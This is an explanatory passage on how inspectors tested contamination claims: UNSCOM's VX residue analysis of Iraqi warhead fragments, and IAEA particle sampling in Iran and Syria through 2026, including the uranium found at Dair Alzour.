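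An Iraqi opposition group leaked the report to the American press, as The Independent reported. According to the Acronym Institute, UNSCOM chairman Richard Butler then told journalists that the result was "utterly unambiguous" and amounted to weaponisation.

Iraq's objections varied. At a meeting in Baghdad in July, international experts judged the results valid. UNSCOM's report of 6 October says Iraq did not challenge the analysis there but kept insisting that it had never put VX in weapons. Butler's letter of 26 October says Iraq could not accept the results. *A Factual Report about the Implementation of Iraq's Obligations* (2002), a statement of Iraq's position, rejects them, arguing that Iraq had never made VX stable enough for munitions. This is a weak reply to a residue test, since VX that spoils within weeks still leaves breakdown products.

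According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war, Iraq also gave UNSCOM its own analysis of warhead fragments and claimed that someone had deliberately tampered with the samples in which the Americans found VX.

### More fragments and three laboratories

In June and July 1998 inspectors wiped other warhead remnants that were still in Iraq. They sent 43 samples to the same American laboratory, 40 to a French one and 40 to a Swiss one. According to the experts' report, all of these samples came from the 20 warheads that Iraq said had held alcohols.

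| Samples | Traces of nerve agent | Breakdown products of a decontaminant | Unidentified compounds without phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first round (44 or 46 fragments) | VX breakdown products on some fragments | None | None |
| United States, second round (43) | None | In five samples | In many samples |
| France (40) | One sample, from a G- or V-type agent | Found | In many samples |
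| Switzerland (40) | None | Found | In many samples |

G-type agents include sarin, and V-type agents include VX. A decontaminant is a chemical that destroys such agents. The main text of the experts' report does not specify the decontaminant, the laboratories' instruments or their detection limits.

The French finding was weak. The French chemists said the compound could have come from something else, such as a detergent, though the Americans knew of no commercial product that would explain it. The French laboratory had earlier reported phosphonic compounds, a group that includes nerve-agent breakdown products, in two samples, but could not confirm the finding when it looked again.

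Twenty-one experts from China, France, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States met with UNSCOM's specialists in New York on 22 and 23 October. They unanimously adopted a report that treated all three laboratories' data as "conclusive and valid". They concluded that the VX breakdown products contradicted Iraq's claim that the warheads had never held a chemical agent. They also thought the decontaminant undermined the claim that the containers had touched only alcohols.

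The experts found no obvious explanation for the difference between the April samples and the later ones. They recommended that UNSCOM ask Iraq to explain "first the origin and history of the fragments" and then the nerve-agent traces. This order made sense because no one could interpret the chemical results without knowing what had happened to the metal.

Each side could publicly cite the results it preferred. The US Department of Defense had already said at a September briefing that the United States stood by its findings (*DoD News Briefing*, 1998). Heiner Staub, an expert at the Swiss laboratory in Spiez, told Vincent Landon of swissinfo that the Swiss and French tests had not confirmed VX. Both statements could be true, because the laboratories had tested different pieces of metal.

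### Why separate fragments are not split samples

Butler had told the Security Council in June that he was sending samples from the original fragments to France and Switzerland, according to the Acronym Institute. But in July a British minister told Parliament that the laboratories would test "fresh samples" (Hansard, 1998). Fresh samples could show how widespread the traces were, but not whether the Americans had analysed the first ones correctly.

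A split sample would have tested that directly. Chemists could have rinsed the residue from one suspect fragment into a solvent, mixed it well and sent a third to each laboratory. If all three had found VX, Iraq could no longer have blamed the American laboratory, though it could still have alleged that someone tampered with the sample before it was split.

The French and Swiss samples were closer to duplicates because, according to the Iraq Inquiry, both sets came from the same 40 fragments. But each wipe removes some of the residue, so the next one may pick up less. Even without making a mistake, the Swiss laboratory could have missed the single trace that the French laboratory reported.

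The first American samples came from different metal than the later ones and were collected in a different month, apparently by a different method, so the two sets were neither split samples nor duplicates. UNSCOM had planned to take the first fragments abroad and sample them in a laboratory, but it wiped the later ones in Iraq. Rinsing a whole piece of metal can recover residue from cracks that a wipe would miss.

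### Testing the explanations

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. If 11 of 46 fragments carried VX traces and every other fragment had the same independent chance of carrying them, the probability that 43 more would all be clean is about 1 in 130,000:

*(35/46)⁴³ ≈ 0.000008*

However, the fragments were not independent. Agent would have touched the inner container but not the outer skin, and Iraq might have filled only a few warheads with VX. The first round also covered fragments from all 45 warheads, while the later rounds covered only 20. All the results could be correct if the inspectors happened to choose mostly inner parts the first time and outer parts the second, or if the VX had been in warheads that Iraq called biological. The report's main text doesn't identify the warheads that the 11 fragments came from.

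Ordinary decay explains little of the difference between April and July. Riches (2013), in *Analysis of Polar Nerve Agent Hydrolysis Products*, writes that VX and sarin first break down into acids that are quite stable in the environment and detectable on weapon fragments. If these acids had lasted seven years in the ground, they are unlikely to have disappeared in those three months.

Differences in sensitivity might explain the French and Swiss results, but the same American laboratory found VX products in the first round and none in the second. That change would require the laboratory to have become much less sensitive in a few weeks, or the second-round wipes to have collected much less material.

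The possibility that Iraq cleaned the fragments fits more of the evidence. All three laboratories found traces of a decontaminant on the later samples, and the first set had none. Reuters read the experts' report as hinting that Iraq might have cleaned the fragments between the two rounds. Iraq had the opportunity, because the metal was still in the country, and had known the American results since mid-June. But a decontaminant breaks VX down into the products the laboratories were looking for, so someone would also have had to wash those away, and it would have been careless to leave traces of the decontaminant behind.

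Iraq could also have decontaminated some warheads in 1991. The French experts suggested that Iraq might have used the chemical to destroy biological agents. UNSCOM and other experts replied that the fragments came from the burial site for chemical warheads, and that Iraq had declared using only potassium permanganate, sometimes with formaldehyde, on its biological warheads. The French suggestion would therefore mean that Iraq's account of its biological warheads was wrong.

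Another possibility is that the wipes, solvents or containers introduced the unidentified compounds, since all three laboratories found them in many of the later samples. An unused wipe sent through the same process, known as a blank, would have tested this, but the experts mention no blanks in their main text.

Contamination inside the American laboratory is a reasonable suspicion, because it had also handled soil from Iraq's VX dump, and residue from that soil would produce the kind of match it reported. Its staff said they had reviewed all their work to confirm there had been no cross-contamination or other mistake. The 43 clean results in the second round give their account some independent support, since a laboratory with a persistent contamination problem would probably have found VX in that round too, but they do not rule out a single accident in May.

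Deliberate tampering is harder to test. The Jamestown Foundation reported that in 1999 Russian officials hinted that UNSCOM staff might have used VX from their Baghdad laboratory to fabricate the evidence. Its article *Former UNSCOM Chairman Hits Back at Moscow, UN Leadership* reports Butler's reply that the laboratory's samples were tiny and that inspectors used them to test Iraqi weapons materials. The small quantity is a weak defence, because a forger would need only a trace. The resemblance to the dump doesn't rule out planting either, since inspectors had samples from there.

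The American laboratory was probably right about the material it received. Iraq's long concealment of its VX programme makes it more believable that the VX came from its own weapons than that someone planted it. But this judgement rests on Iraq's conduct as much as on the samples, and a government that distrusted UNSCOM could reasonably disagree.

### What later investigators added

UNSCOM reported in its final review, *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*, that it had accounted for 43 to 45 of the 45 warheads and had found VX breakdown products on some of them. Counting the wreckage could not show what the warheads had held. When the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, Iraq's records of its 1990 VX production were still missing.

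In March 2003, UNMOVIC discussed with Iraq a plan to measure how much VX lay in the dump, but its inspectors had to withdraw before the war began. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, concluded that the country's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". This is strong evidence against the fear that the VX traces pointed to a stockpile Iraq was still hiding in 1998. It is much weaker evidence about whether the warheads had ever held VX, because Iraq could have filled them before 1991 and kept none afterwards. UNMOVIC noted in *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) that the Iraq Survey Group had also found Iraq's explanation of its VX production and weaponisation inadequate.

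UNMOVIC had changed its procedures in response to the dispute. At least two approved outside laboratories would independently analyse each sample, while one portion would go to Iraq and another would be kept in reserve. UNMOVIC would own the raw data and would alone be responsible for the conclusions. It also advised inspectors to sample early and routinely. UN inspectors had first checked the warhead fragments in 1992, but nobody had sampled them thoroughly until 1998.

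## Iran, 2003 to 2008: enriched uranium on imported centrifuge parts

The experts who studied Iraq's warheads had several explanations for the laboratories' results but no good way to test them. The IAEA was better able to test Iran's explanation for the highly enriched uranium (HEU, at least 20% uranium-235) that the agency's swipes picked up at two centrifuge sites in 2003. Iran said the particles had entered the country on second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency traced most of the parts to Pakistan, tested Pakistani parts for comparison, and reported in 2005 that Iran was probably right about most of the HEU.

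### Enriched particles in a plant that had not started

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. It said it had started work on centrifuges in 1997, relying on published information and computer simulations, and had never tested them with uranium.

Inspectors took baseline swipes at the pilot plant between March and June, before Iran put any uranium into it, so the swipes should have contained no enriched uranium. But samples from the plant's chemical traps, which catch stray uranium gas, contained HEU that did not match the material Iran had declared, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to the Board dated 26 August. The agency gave Iran the results on 11 June, two weeks before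 Iran fed uranium into the first centrifuge.

The obvious explanations for the enriched uranium were that Iran had secretly produced or bought it. In August, Iran instead blamed imported centrifuge parts, which contradicted its claim to have developed the technology alone. In the same round of meetings, it said that the programme had really begun in 1985, a foreign intermediary had supplied drawings around 1987, and about 2,000 components had come from abroad. The agency's experts had already recognised the machines as an early European design. They also thought Iran could not have reached this level without testing centrifuges with uranium gas.

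### The delay at Kalaye Electric

Iran had made and assembled centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran belonging to its atomic energy organisation, before moving the work to Natanz. In March 2003 Iran refused to let inspectors take swipe samples at the workshop and kept them out of one building, saying it was used for storage and that no keys were available. It refused sampling again in July.

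When inspectors finally took samples between 9 and 12 August, they noticed that the site had changed considerably since March. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The swipes still picked up HEU and low-enriched uranium (LEU), which has more uranium-235 than natural uranium but less than 20%. The IAEA's November 2003 report under the same title records that neither matched Iran's declared stock.

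Iran's account of the workshop then proved false. In early October officials told inspectors that Iran had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye, but at the end of the month they showed them to inspectors at Natanz. On 21 October, as a Board deadline approached, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. The tests had used 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran had previously said that this gas escaped through leaking valves.

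This admission did not explain the HEU or the LEU above 1.2% uranium-235, the highest level Iran said its tests had reached. If Iran was telling the truth about the tests, most of the enriched particles must have come from somewhere else.

The agency later concluded that Iran had renovated part of the workshop to prevent inspectors from detecting the use of nuclear material. Some particles remained after the renovation, but inspectors never saw the equipment in place and could not swipe it there, which made it harder to tell which machine a particle on a wall or floor had come from. They recovered some of this information because Iran had moved the equipment instead of destroying it. The machines for balancing centrifuge rotors, for example, carried the same unusual particles as the workshop.

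### What the particles showed

By November 2004 inspectors had taken about 300 samples at places where Iran said it had made, processed or stored centrifuge parts. The IAEA's November 2004 report in the same series sorts the particles by enrichment level and location:

| Share of uranium-235 | Where inspectors found it |
|---|---|
| Below 20% (LEU) | Most of the contamination on Iranian-made parts; also on imported parts |
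| About 36% | Kalaye, mainly in one room, and the balancing machines moved from there |
| About 54% | Imported parts and rotors assembled from them; some at Kalaye; chemical traps at the Natanz pilot plant before it started |
| Up to about 70% | Imported parts, Kalaye and its balancing machines |

Several of these patterns supported Iran's account. HEU was common on imported parts, while Iranian-made parts carried mainly LEU. If Iran had produced HEU in its own machines, the Iranian-made parts in those machines should have carried it too. The particles of 54% enriched uranium in the traps at Natanz were there before the plant enriched anything, so they probably arrived with the equipment.

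The places with particles enriched to as much as 70% had almost no depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment. A plant that starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste produces more than 120 kilograms of depleted uranium for each kilogram of product at 54%. A workshop enriching natural uranium would therefore probably leave both enriched and depleted dust. Parts from the upper stages of a foreign plant would have handled only enriched uranium, so they would carry little or no depleted material. The lack of depleted uranium doesn't completely rule out enrichment in Iran, because a workshop that started with low-enriched uranium could also have produced little of it.

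The 36% particles were harder to explain. They were concentrated in one room at Kalaye, where they outnumbered particles of every other enrichment level. One might expect dust from a mixed collection of used parts to leave a broader range.

The evidence from uranium-236 was also ambiguous. Many particles found in Iran contained more of this reactor-made isotope than usual, which suggested that someone had enriched uranium recovered from used reactor fuel. Some measurements supplied by a possible country of origin showed elevated uranium-236 too, but at a different level. Information from the main supplier country suggested that not all the HEU had come from that country.

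The LEU on Iranian-made parts had at least two possible explanations. Iran might have used the parts to enrich uranium, or they might have picked up dust from quality-control equipment that Iran also used on imported parts. The agency considered the second possible. Such transfer makes a contamination claim harder to test, because uranium from one imported rotor can end up on parts that never left Iran.

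In November 2004 the agency judged that the samples tended, "on balance", to support Iran's explanation for much of the contamination. It continued to investigate whether Iran had secretly enriched uranium, imported undeclared uranium, or bought contaminated equipment from another supplier.

### Testing parts from Pakistan

Iran's explanation was testable because Iran had named a physical source that still existed outside the country. If used centrifuge parts had brought the uranium in, other parts from the same supplier should carry similar particles. If they didn't, the explanation would be doubtful.

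In October 2003 Iran said it did not know where the equipment came from because it had bought through third parties, according to the Sun Journal. But it gave the agency a list of imported parts and indicated which batches it thought were contaminated. By November the agency had information about the parts' origin. Most had come from Pakistan through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

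The agency wanted to take its own samples from Pakistani centrifuges instead of relying on Pakistan's measurements. Pakistan has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency had to negotiate. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation* reports that inspectors took swipe samples at several locations in Pakistan, but The Himalayan Times wrote that Pakistan would not allow the agency to analyse centrifuge parts on its soil. In March 2005 Pakistan confirmed to Dawn that the agency had asked it to send parts to Vienna. The NZ Herald reported that by late May Pakistan had sent components of what it called an "old and discarded centrifuge", to be analysed in the presence of Pakistani experts.

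The comparison was imperfect because Pakistan chose the parts, so a mismatch might only have meant that it had sent pieces of the wrong machine. A match was more informative because, to fake one, Pakistan would have needed to know the detailed composition of the particles in Iran and find parts that matched. It also had no obvious reason to fake a match, since a match confirmed that its technology had leaked.

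Scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia also reviewed the agency's data in secret over nine months. *No Proof Found of Iran Arms Program* (Linzer, 2005) reported that the group had traced the bomb-grade uranium to contaminated Pakistani equipment. Lewis's *IAEA Clears Iran on HEU* quotes Linzer as writing that the group had "definitively matched" samples of the highly enriched uranium (HEU) with equipment that Pakistan had handed over. American participation made the result more convincing, because the United States had cited the HEU as strong evidence of a weapons programme. A diplomat quoted in SpaceWar's *UN Nuke Agency To Clear Iran On Uranium Charge Diplomats Say* described further checks by independent laboratories and experts as the final step of quality control.

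The IAEA was more cautious in public. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its Director General, told the Board in September 2005 that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's claim that "most" of the observed HEU was of foreign origin (ElBaradei, in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*). In its report that month, the agency said it could not yet reach a definite conclusion about the remaining HEU and the LEU, according to the Arms Control Association. The two accounts are compatible, because matching some particles to Pakistani equipment does not show where all the others came from.

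The agency also tested Iran's claim that the network had stored the parts in another country in the mid-1990s before shipping them on. In November 2005, the IAEA reported to its Board that samples from a storage site there showed no trace of nuclear material. This is only weak evidence against Iran's account, since the parts might have been in sealed packaging and about ten years had passed.

### Other claims that inspectors could check

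Iran blamed contamination or leaks for other findings, and inspectors did not always accept its explanations. In 2003 they found undeclared depleted uranium in samples from the hot cells of Tehran's research reactor and from a nearby laboratory. Iran suggested that some of it had come from shielded containers sent by other countries. The agency compared the particles with samples it had taken in those countries and concluded that the containers could have been the source.

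Iran had blamed leaking valves for the missing gas, but later admitted using the gas in centrifuges. It still had to explain the uranium contamination in the room where it had stored the gas bottles. In February 2004 it blamed leaks from a different set of bottles. The IAEA did not consider this technically plausible, but said it could pursue the matter only if new information appeared.

Inspectors also found HEU on containers at a waste store in Karaj. Iran said the containers had held leaking fuel from the Tehran reactor. This time it supplied an old report on the leaks and figures for how much of its uranium each fuel assembly had used up. The figures matched most of the particles, and the agency accepted the explanation in August 2007.

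Iran had concealed much of its programme, so inspectors had little reason to trust its word alone in any of these cases. They could still accept some of its explanations because they could check them independently against containers, fuel records and centrifuge parts. Years later, Iran claimed that an unknown saboteur had left the uranium found at a different site, and inspectors have much less evidence to check a claim like that against.

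### What the explanation revealed

The imported parts helped Iran explain the HEU but drew attention to its secret purchases. Investigators pieced together a history in which Iran received centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987, then components for 500 centrifuges and a duplicate set of drawings in the mid-1990s. Iran reported 13 official meetings with the supply network between 1994 and 1999. In January 2004 it also admitted receiving drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2.

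In 2005, inspectors saw more documents from the network. One described how to cast and machine uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in the cores of nuclear weapons. Iran said the network had supplied this document on its own initiative. The agency asked for a copy, and the document became a separate item in its investigation.

The IAEA's November 2003 list of Iran's reporting failures covered nuclear material and the places that handled it, but not the purchases of centrifuge parts. It did include the centrifuge tests at Kalaye and Iran's failure to declare the facility used for them. On 24 September 2005, the same month that ElBaradei largely supported Iran's explanation for the HEU particles, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Even if that explanation was mostly correct, it did not excuse Iran's failures to report.

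### How the question was closed

In early 2007 the IAEA still described the source of the LEU and HEU at the centrifuge sites as unresolved. That August, the IAEA and Iran agreed on a work plan to settle the remaining questions about Iran's past nuclear work. The plan, attached to the IAEA's report to the Board that month, repeated the judgement that the findings tended to support a foreign origin for the HEU. It listed only one remaining contamination issue, at a technical university in Tehran.

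The plan cited no new particle measurements and did not mention the LEU at the centrifuge sites. The two sides therefore appear to have closed that part of the question by agreement, without a laboratory match for every type of particle. This may have been a sensible use of inspectors' time, but an agreement is weaker than a finding that all the uranium came from Pakistan.

Inspectors took the university samples in January 2006 by swiping equipment that a former head of Iran's Physics Research Centre had bought. The samples contained a few particles of natural uranium and HEU. Under the plan, Iran would discuss the particles once the two sides had settled the history of its centrifuge programme.

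Dawn's *Iran generally truthful on N-issue* (2007) reported that in November 2007 the agency concluded that Iran's answers about that history were consistent with its own findings. Iran treated the matter as closed, but the Arms Control Association pointed out that the agency had not closed it and was still seeking corroboration. According to the IAEA, ElBaradei said in February 2008 that the agency had made good progress in clarifying the outstanding issues about Iran's past activities, with one exception. The exception was Iran's alleged studies on making a weapon, not the contamination.

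## Syria, 2008 to 2026: uranium particles at a bombed building

The IAEA could test Iran's explanation for its enriched uranium because Pakistan still had similar centrifuge parts, but Syria's explanation for the uranium particles found there was much harder to test. In June 2008, inspectors took samples at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, where Israel had bombed a building nine months earlier. Laboratories found processed uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. The missiles had exploded, Syria said it had disposed of the wreckage, and Israel would not say what the missiles contained. The agency thought Syria's explanation improbable but could not establish where the uranium had come from. In 2026, under a new Syrian government, inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of undeclared uranium metal in Syria, most of it in fuel rods.

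### Sampling a cleared site

A few weeks after the attack, President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the building was military, unfinished and empty, according to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026). The IAEA did not hear the allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor until May 2008. By then little was left to inspect. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the agency's fullest assessment of the site, reports that Syria removed much of the equipment, then demolished and buried the rest within seven weeks of the bombing.

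Syria let inspectors visit on 23 June 2008 and take environmental samples, but did not show them the debris, the salvaged equipment or any documents about the building. The samples contained a "significant number" of particles of anthropogenic natural uranium, meaning that it came from human activity rather than the local soil. Natural uranium can fuel the type of reactor alleged to have been there, which is cooled by gas and uses graphite to slow neutrons.

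Inspectors also found particles of graphite and stainless steel, which were weaker evidence. The graphite particles were too small to test for reactor-grade purity, and the types of steel had both nuclear and other uses.

According to the allegation made to the agency, nobody had yet put nuclear material into the reactor, which made the uranium harder to explain. If that was correct, the particles must have reached the site some other way, perhaps from fuel stored nearby or on the clothes and tools of people who had worked with uranium elsewhere.

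### The missile explanation

Syria's claim had some basis, because some armies use uranium, which is very dense, in armour-piercing weapons. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009), a report dated 19 February, nevertheless gave the missile explanation a "low probability". Several of the agency's network laboratories had analysed the samples further and found more particles, which were inconsistent with uranium munitions in isotopic composition, chemical composition and shape.

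The report contains no measurements, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Uranium munitions are normally made of depleted uranium, which contains around 0.2% uranium-235. Natural uranium has more than three times as much, so a laboratory is unlikely to confuse the two. Weapons makers often add a little titanium to strengthen the metal. Uranium that strikes a hard target tends to melt and burn, leaving many rounded particles, while dust from a chemical process usually looks different.

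These are good reasons to reject ordinary uranium munitions, but they can't rule out an unusual weapon that contained natural uranium. The agency therefore asked Israel in November 2008 whether its munitions could have been the source. Israel replied on 24 December that it "could not have been the source of the uranium particles". The agency asked for specifics in May 2009 and had received no answer by November, according to its report that month.

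Israel's denial is weak evidence, since any government in its position would probably have said the same. A list of the materials in the missiles would have been more useful, and an unused missile of the same type would have been better still. The agency could have compared the missile with the particles, as it had compared Pakistani centrifuge parts with particles found in Iran. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until 2018, which may explain why it gave so little detail.

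The agency also considered whether Israeli aircraft had scattered the uranium over the site, deliberately or not, separately from the missiles. The IAEA's September 2010 report on Syria gave this a low probability too, partly because of how the particles were distributed among the sampling locations. Dust released from an aircraft would probably settle over a wide area, whereas dust from a building should be concentrated around it. But the agency did not publish the distribution, and Syria had levelled the site before anyone took samples. Earth-moving could have buried some particles and spread others, so the distribution is probably weaker evidence than the particles' composition.

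### The debris that nobody could sample

Sampling the wreckage would have been the best test. In November 2008 the agency asked to take samples from the building's debris and any salvaged equipment, and at the places where Syria had taken them. It later asked for the remains of the munitions. A missile fragment carrying natural uranium of the same composition as the particles would have strongly supported Syria's explanation. Uranium deep inside a salvaged pipe or valve would have been much harder to blame on a missile.

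Syria replied that it had disposed of the debris, so access was impossible. The agency also asked for any analysis Syria had made of the materials used in the bombing, but received none. By its own account, Syria had thrown away the evidence most likely to clear it. Only Syria could have kept the missile fragments, and it had good reason to keep them if they really contained uranium, although armies do sometimes clear bombed sites for ordinary reasons, such as to hide a secret weapon or recover equipment.

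Syria also argued on legal grounds that it owed the agency no further information, because the site was military and non-nuclear, and that the particles did not amount to undeclared nuclear material. The agency answered that the safeguards agreement makes no exception for military sites. Syria's argument about the particles was right in a narrow sense, since they weighed far less than any quantity a state would normally declare. But the agency was concerned about the larger stock they might have come from, and replied that the particles raised questions about whether Syria's declaration was complete.

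### Similar particles in Damascus

The agency had more success with particles from a small research reactor in Damascus, where Syria eventually gave it something to test. Routine samples that inspectors took from the reactor's hot cells and related equipment in August 2008 contained anthropogenic natural uranium that Syria had not declared. The IAEA's June 2009 report on Syria did not rule out a connection with Dair Alzour.

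Syria first suggested that the particles came from reference materials used in laboratory analysis, or from a shielded transport container. Inspectors sampled both and found no such particles. In November 2009 Syria offered other possible sources, including yellowcake (a uranium concentrate) from a pilot plant in Homs. It then said that staff at the reactor had used this yellowcake to make tens of grams of uranyl nitrate, a uranium compound, without reporting it.

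The new account was also incomplete. In March 2010 inspectors identified another small quantity of undeclared uranyl nitrate, and Syria changed its account of where in the facility the work had taken place. Inspectors did not visit Homs until April 2011, when they sampled specific batches of yellowcake and talked to the researchers. The agency then concluded that Syria's explanation was "not inconsistent" with its findings and moved the matter to routine safeguards.

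That phrase is weaker than a match, but in the Damascus case the agency could at least test two explanations by sampling the supposed sources, and it rejected the first. It never had a source to sample at Dair Alzour. The Damascus case also gives some reason to doubt Syria's other claims, because Syria offered innocent sources before admitting the unreported work.

### The finding of 2011

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The particles contributed to this conclusion, but most of the evidence concerned the building and its water supply.

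The building's dimensions were similar to those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Images taken shortly after the bombing showed what appeared to be a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. Pipes could carry river water to the building and back, and the pumps were powerful enough to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometres away. But Syria connected the pumping system to that plant only after the bombing.

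Member states that the agency did not name supplied some of the images. A government that distrusted those states could question their images, but would have had more trouble dismissing the commercial satellite images or the pumps that inspectors had seen. The agency acknowledged that absolute proof was impossible and that it had to draw reasonable inferences. It still did not know where the uranium particles came from.

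In June 2011 the Board of Governors adopted a resolution finding Syria in non-compliance and reporting it to the UN Security Council. According to the summary of the resolution in the IAEA's August 2024 report on Syria, the violation was building an undeclared reactor and failing to provide its design information. The finding therefore did not depend on proving how the particles had reached the site.

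### New samples and a hidden store

In February 2012 Syria told the agency it would give a detailed response later, citing the difficult security situation. More than a decade passed, and the agency was still waiting. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, met Assad in March 2024, and they agreed to try again to resolve the outstanding questions. The agency had been told that three locations were connected with Dair Alzour. That June, Syria let inspectors take samples at two of them and promised a visit to the third.

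The agency's reports show that inspectors sampled the bombed site in June 2008 and that the 2024 visits were to the related locations. Because the two sets of samples came from different places, the later ones could not directly confirm the earlier result. Some later accounts confuse the visits. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, writes that Assad's government refused access to the bombed site in 2008 and that the agency sampled it before his fall in 2024.

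The agency reported the new results in September 2025, after Assad's overthrow. Its inspectors had sampled all three locations by then, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). One had yielded a significant number of anthropogenic natural uranium particles, which the new authorities said they could not explain, as 963 Media reported. Missiles fired at Dair Alzour could hardly account for particles at a separate location, so the result made undeclared nuclear work in Syria more likely. Inspectors had already returned to that location for more samples in June 2025.

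On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the agency about a previously undeclared site and invited it to verify any nuclear material there. Grossi visited with inspectors on 18 August. The Syrian foreign minister said the team took samples that morning (Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet, *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu*, 2026). Grossi later described tearing down walls and squeezing through narrow passages to reach material in scattered boxes (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

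The agency reported that the boxes held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*. Inspectors installed cameras, and the material is now under safeguards. Before this announcement, a U.S. official had told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that material stored at a site connected with the reactor included yellowcake, which is several processing steps further from reactor fuel than uranium metal.

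These inspections took place in August 2026. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), which carries the Associated Press' own report, dates both Syria's July notification and the August visits to that year, as does Zappei. A summary published with the Associated Press' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026) wrongly dates the inspections to August 2024, when Assad was still in power. The IAEA's 26 August 2024 report to the Board mentions no such discovery.

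### What the discovery confirmed

Inspectors returned to the bombed site on 29 August 2026. Excavation had uncovered cooling infrastructure there, which the agency found consistent with a nuclear reactor. In its confidential report of 1 September, the agency said it could now establish that the former government had failed to declare the reactor, a plant that made its fuel and the place where the fuel was stored. The new authorities supplied design information for all three and accounting reports for the nuclear material, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*.

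The inspectors could verify the metal themselves, so they did not have to rely on the word of the new government, which had an interest in blaming its predecessor and ending the investigation. The quantity of fuel also fits the earlier finding. In 2011 the agency estimated from photographs and other information that the reactor core had 843 fuel channels. Fifty-five tonnes would be about 65 kilograms per channel, and the total is close to the roughly 50 tonnes usually given for a full load of fuel at Yongbyon.

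The discovery therefore confirmed the agency's conclusion that Syria had been building a reactor, and its suspicion that Syria had undeclared uranium. It did not establish where the 2008 particles came from. The Associated Press, AFP and Reuters accounts of the September report do not mention a match between those particles and the metal.

A match would be hard to show. All natural uranium contains nearly the same share of uranium-235, so a matching share would be weak evidence. Dating single particles would hardly help either, because small particles of natural uranium contain too little thorium. Impurities from the fuel plant could be more distinctive, if the agency still has enough of the 2008 material to measure them.

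Even without a match, the missile explanation is much less believable than it was in 2011, when nobody had found a Syrian source for the particles at Dair Alzour. Inspectors have since found tonnes of uranium fuel and scrap, and established that Syria made fuel for the reactor. Dust from that work could easily have reached the building on people, equipment or the fuel itself.

On 9 September 2026 the Board adopted by consensus a resolution stating that Syria was no longer in non-compliance. Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had submitted it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. Eight days earlier, the agency was still waiting for results from environmental samples taken at two other locations, where inspectors had seen no nuclear material or equipment.

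The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, said that information was still missing about the full scope of the project, including plans to extract plutonium from spent fuel and North Korea's role. Grossi said that nobody was currently asking him to investigate the alleged North Korean connection further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

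## Iran, 2019 to 2026: uranium particles and the claim of sabotage

Syria blamed Israeli missiles for the uranium at its bombed building, and Iran blames saboteurs for the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin, two sites near Tehran where IAEA inspectors took samples in 2019 and 2020. Even careful handling of the samples would not reveal whether someone had planted the particles before the inspectors arrived. The agency rejected Iran's claim because Iran offered little to support it and other evidence pointed to a nuclear store. But the agency has not published the measurements behind one of its main arguments, that particles from Turquzabad match uranium from an Iranian laboratory.

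### What inspectors found at three sites

On 27 September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Has Amassed Even More Near Weapons-grade Uranium, UN Watchdog Says*, he said it was hidden at a rug-cleaning plant, and Iran denied the claim. The IAEA could not confirm the claim at first, so it monitored the site with commercial satellite images. From early November the images showed people scraping the ground and landscaping. Inspectors took samples on 22 February 2019, almost five months after the speech.

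The agency also asked to visit Varamin and a site it calls Marivan, which has an explosives test area and a support area. Iran refused in January 2020 but agreed that August. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25), the agency's report of 31 May 2025, gives its fullest account of all these places.

| Site | Sampled | Uranium particles | Demolition or cleaning seen by the agency |
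|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | February 2019 | Processed natural uranium; low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, some of it up to 18% uranium-235; slightly depleted uranium | July 2018 to February 2019 |
| Marivan | August 2020 | Depleted uranium, in the support area | July 2019 to January 2021 |
| Varamin | September 2020 | Processed natural uranium | January to May 2004 |

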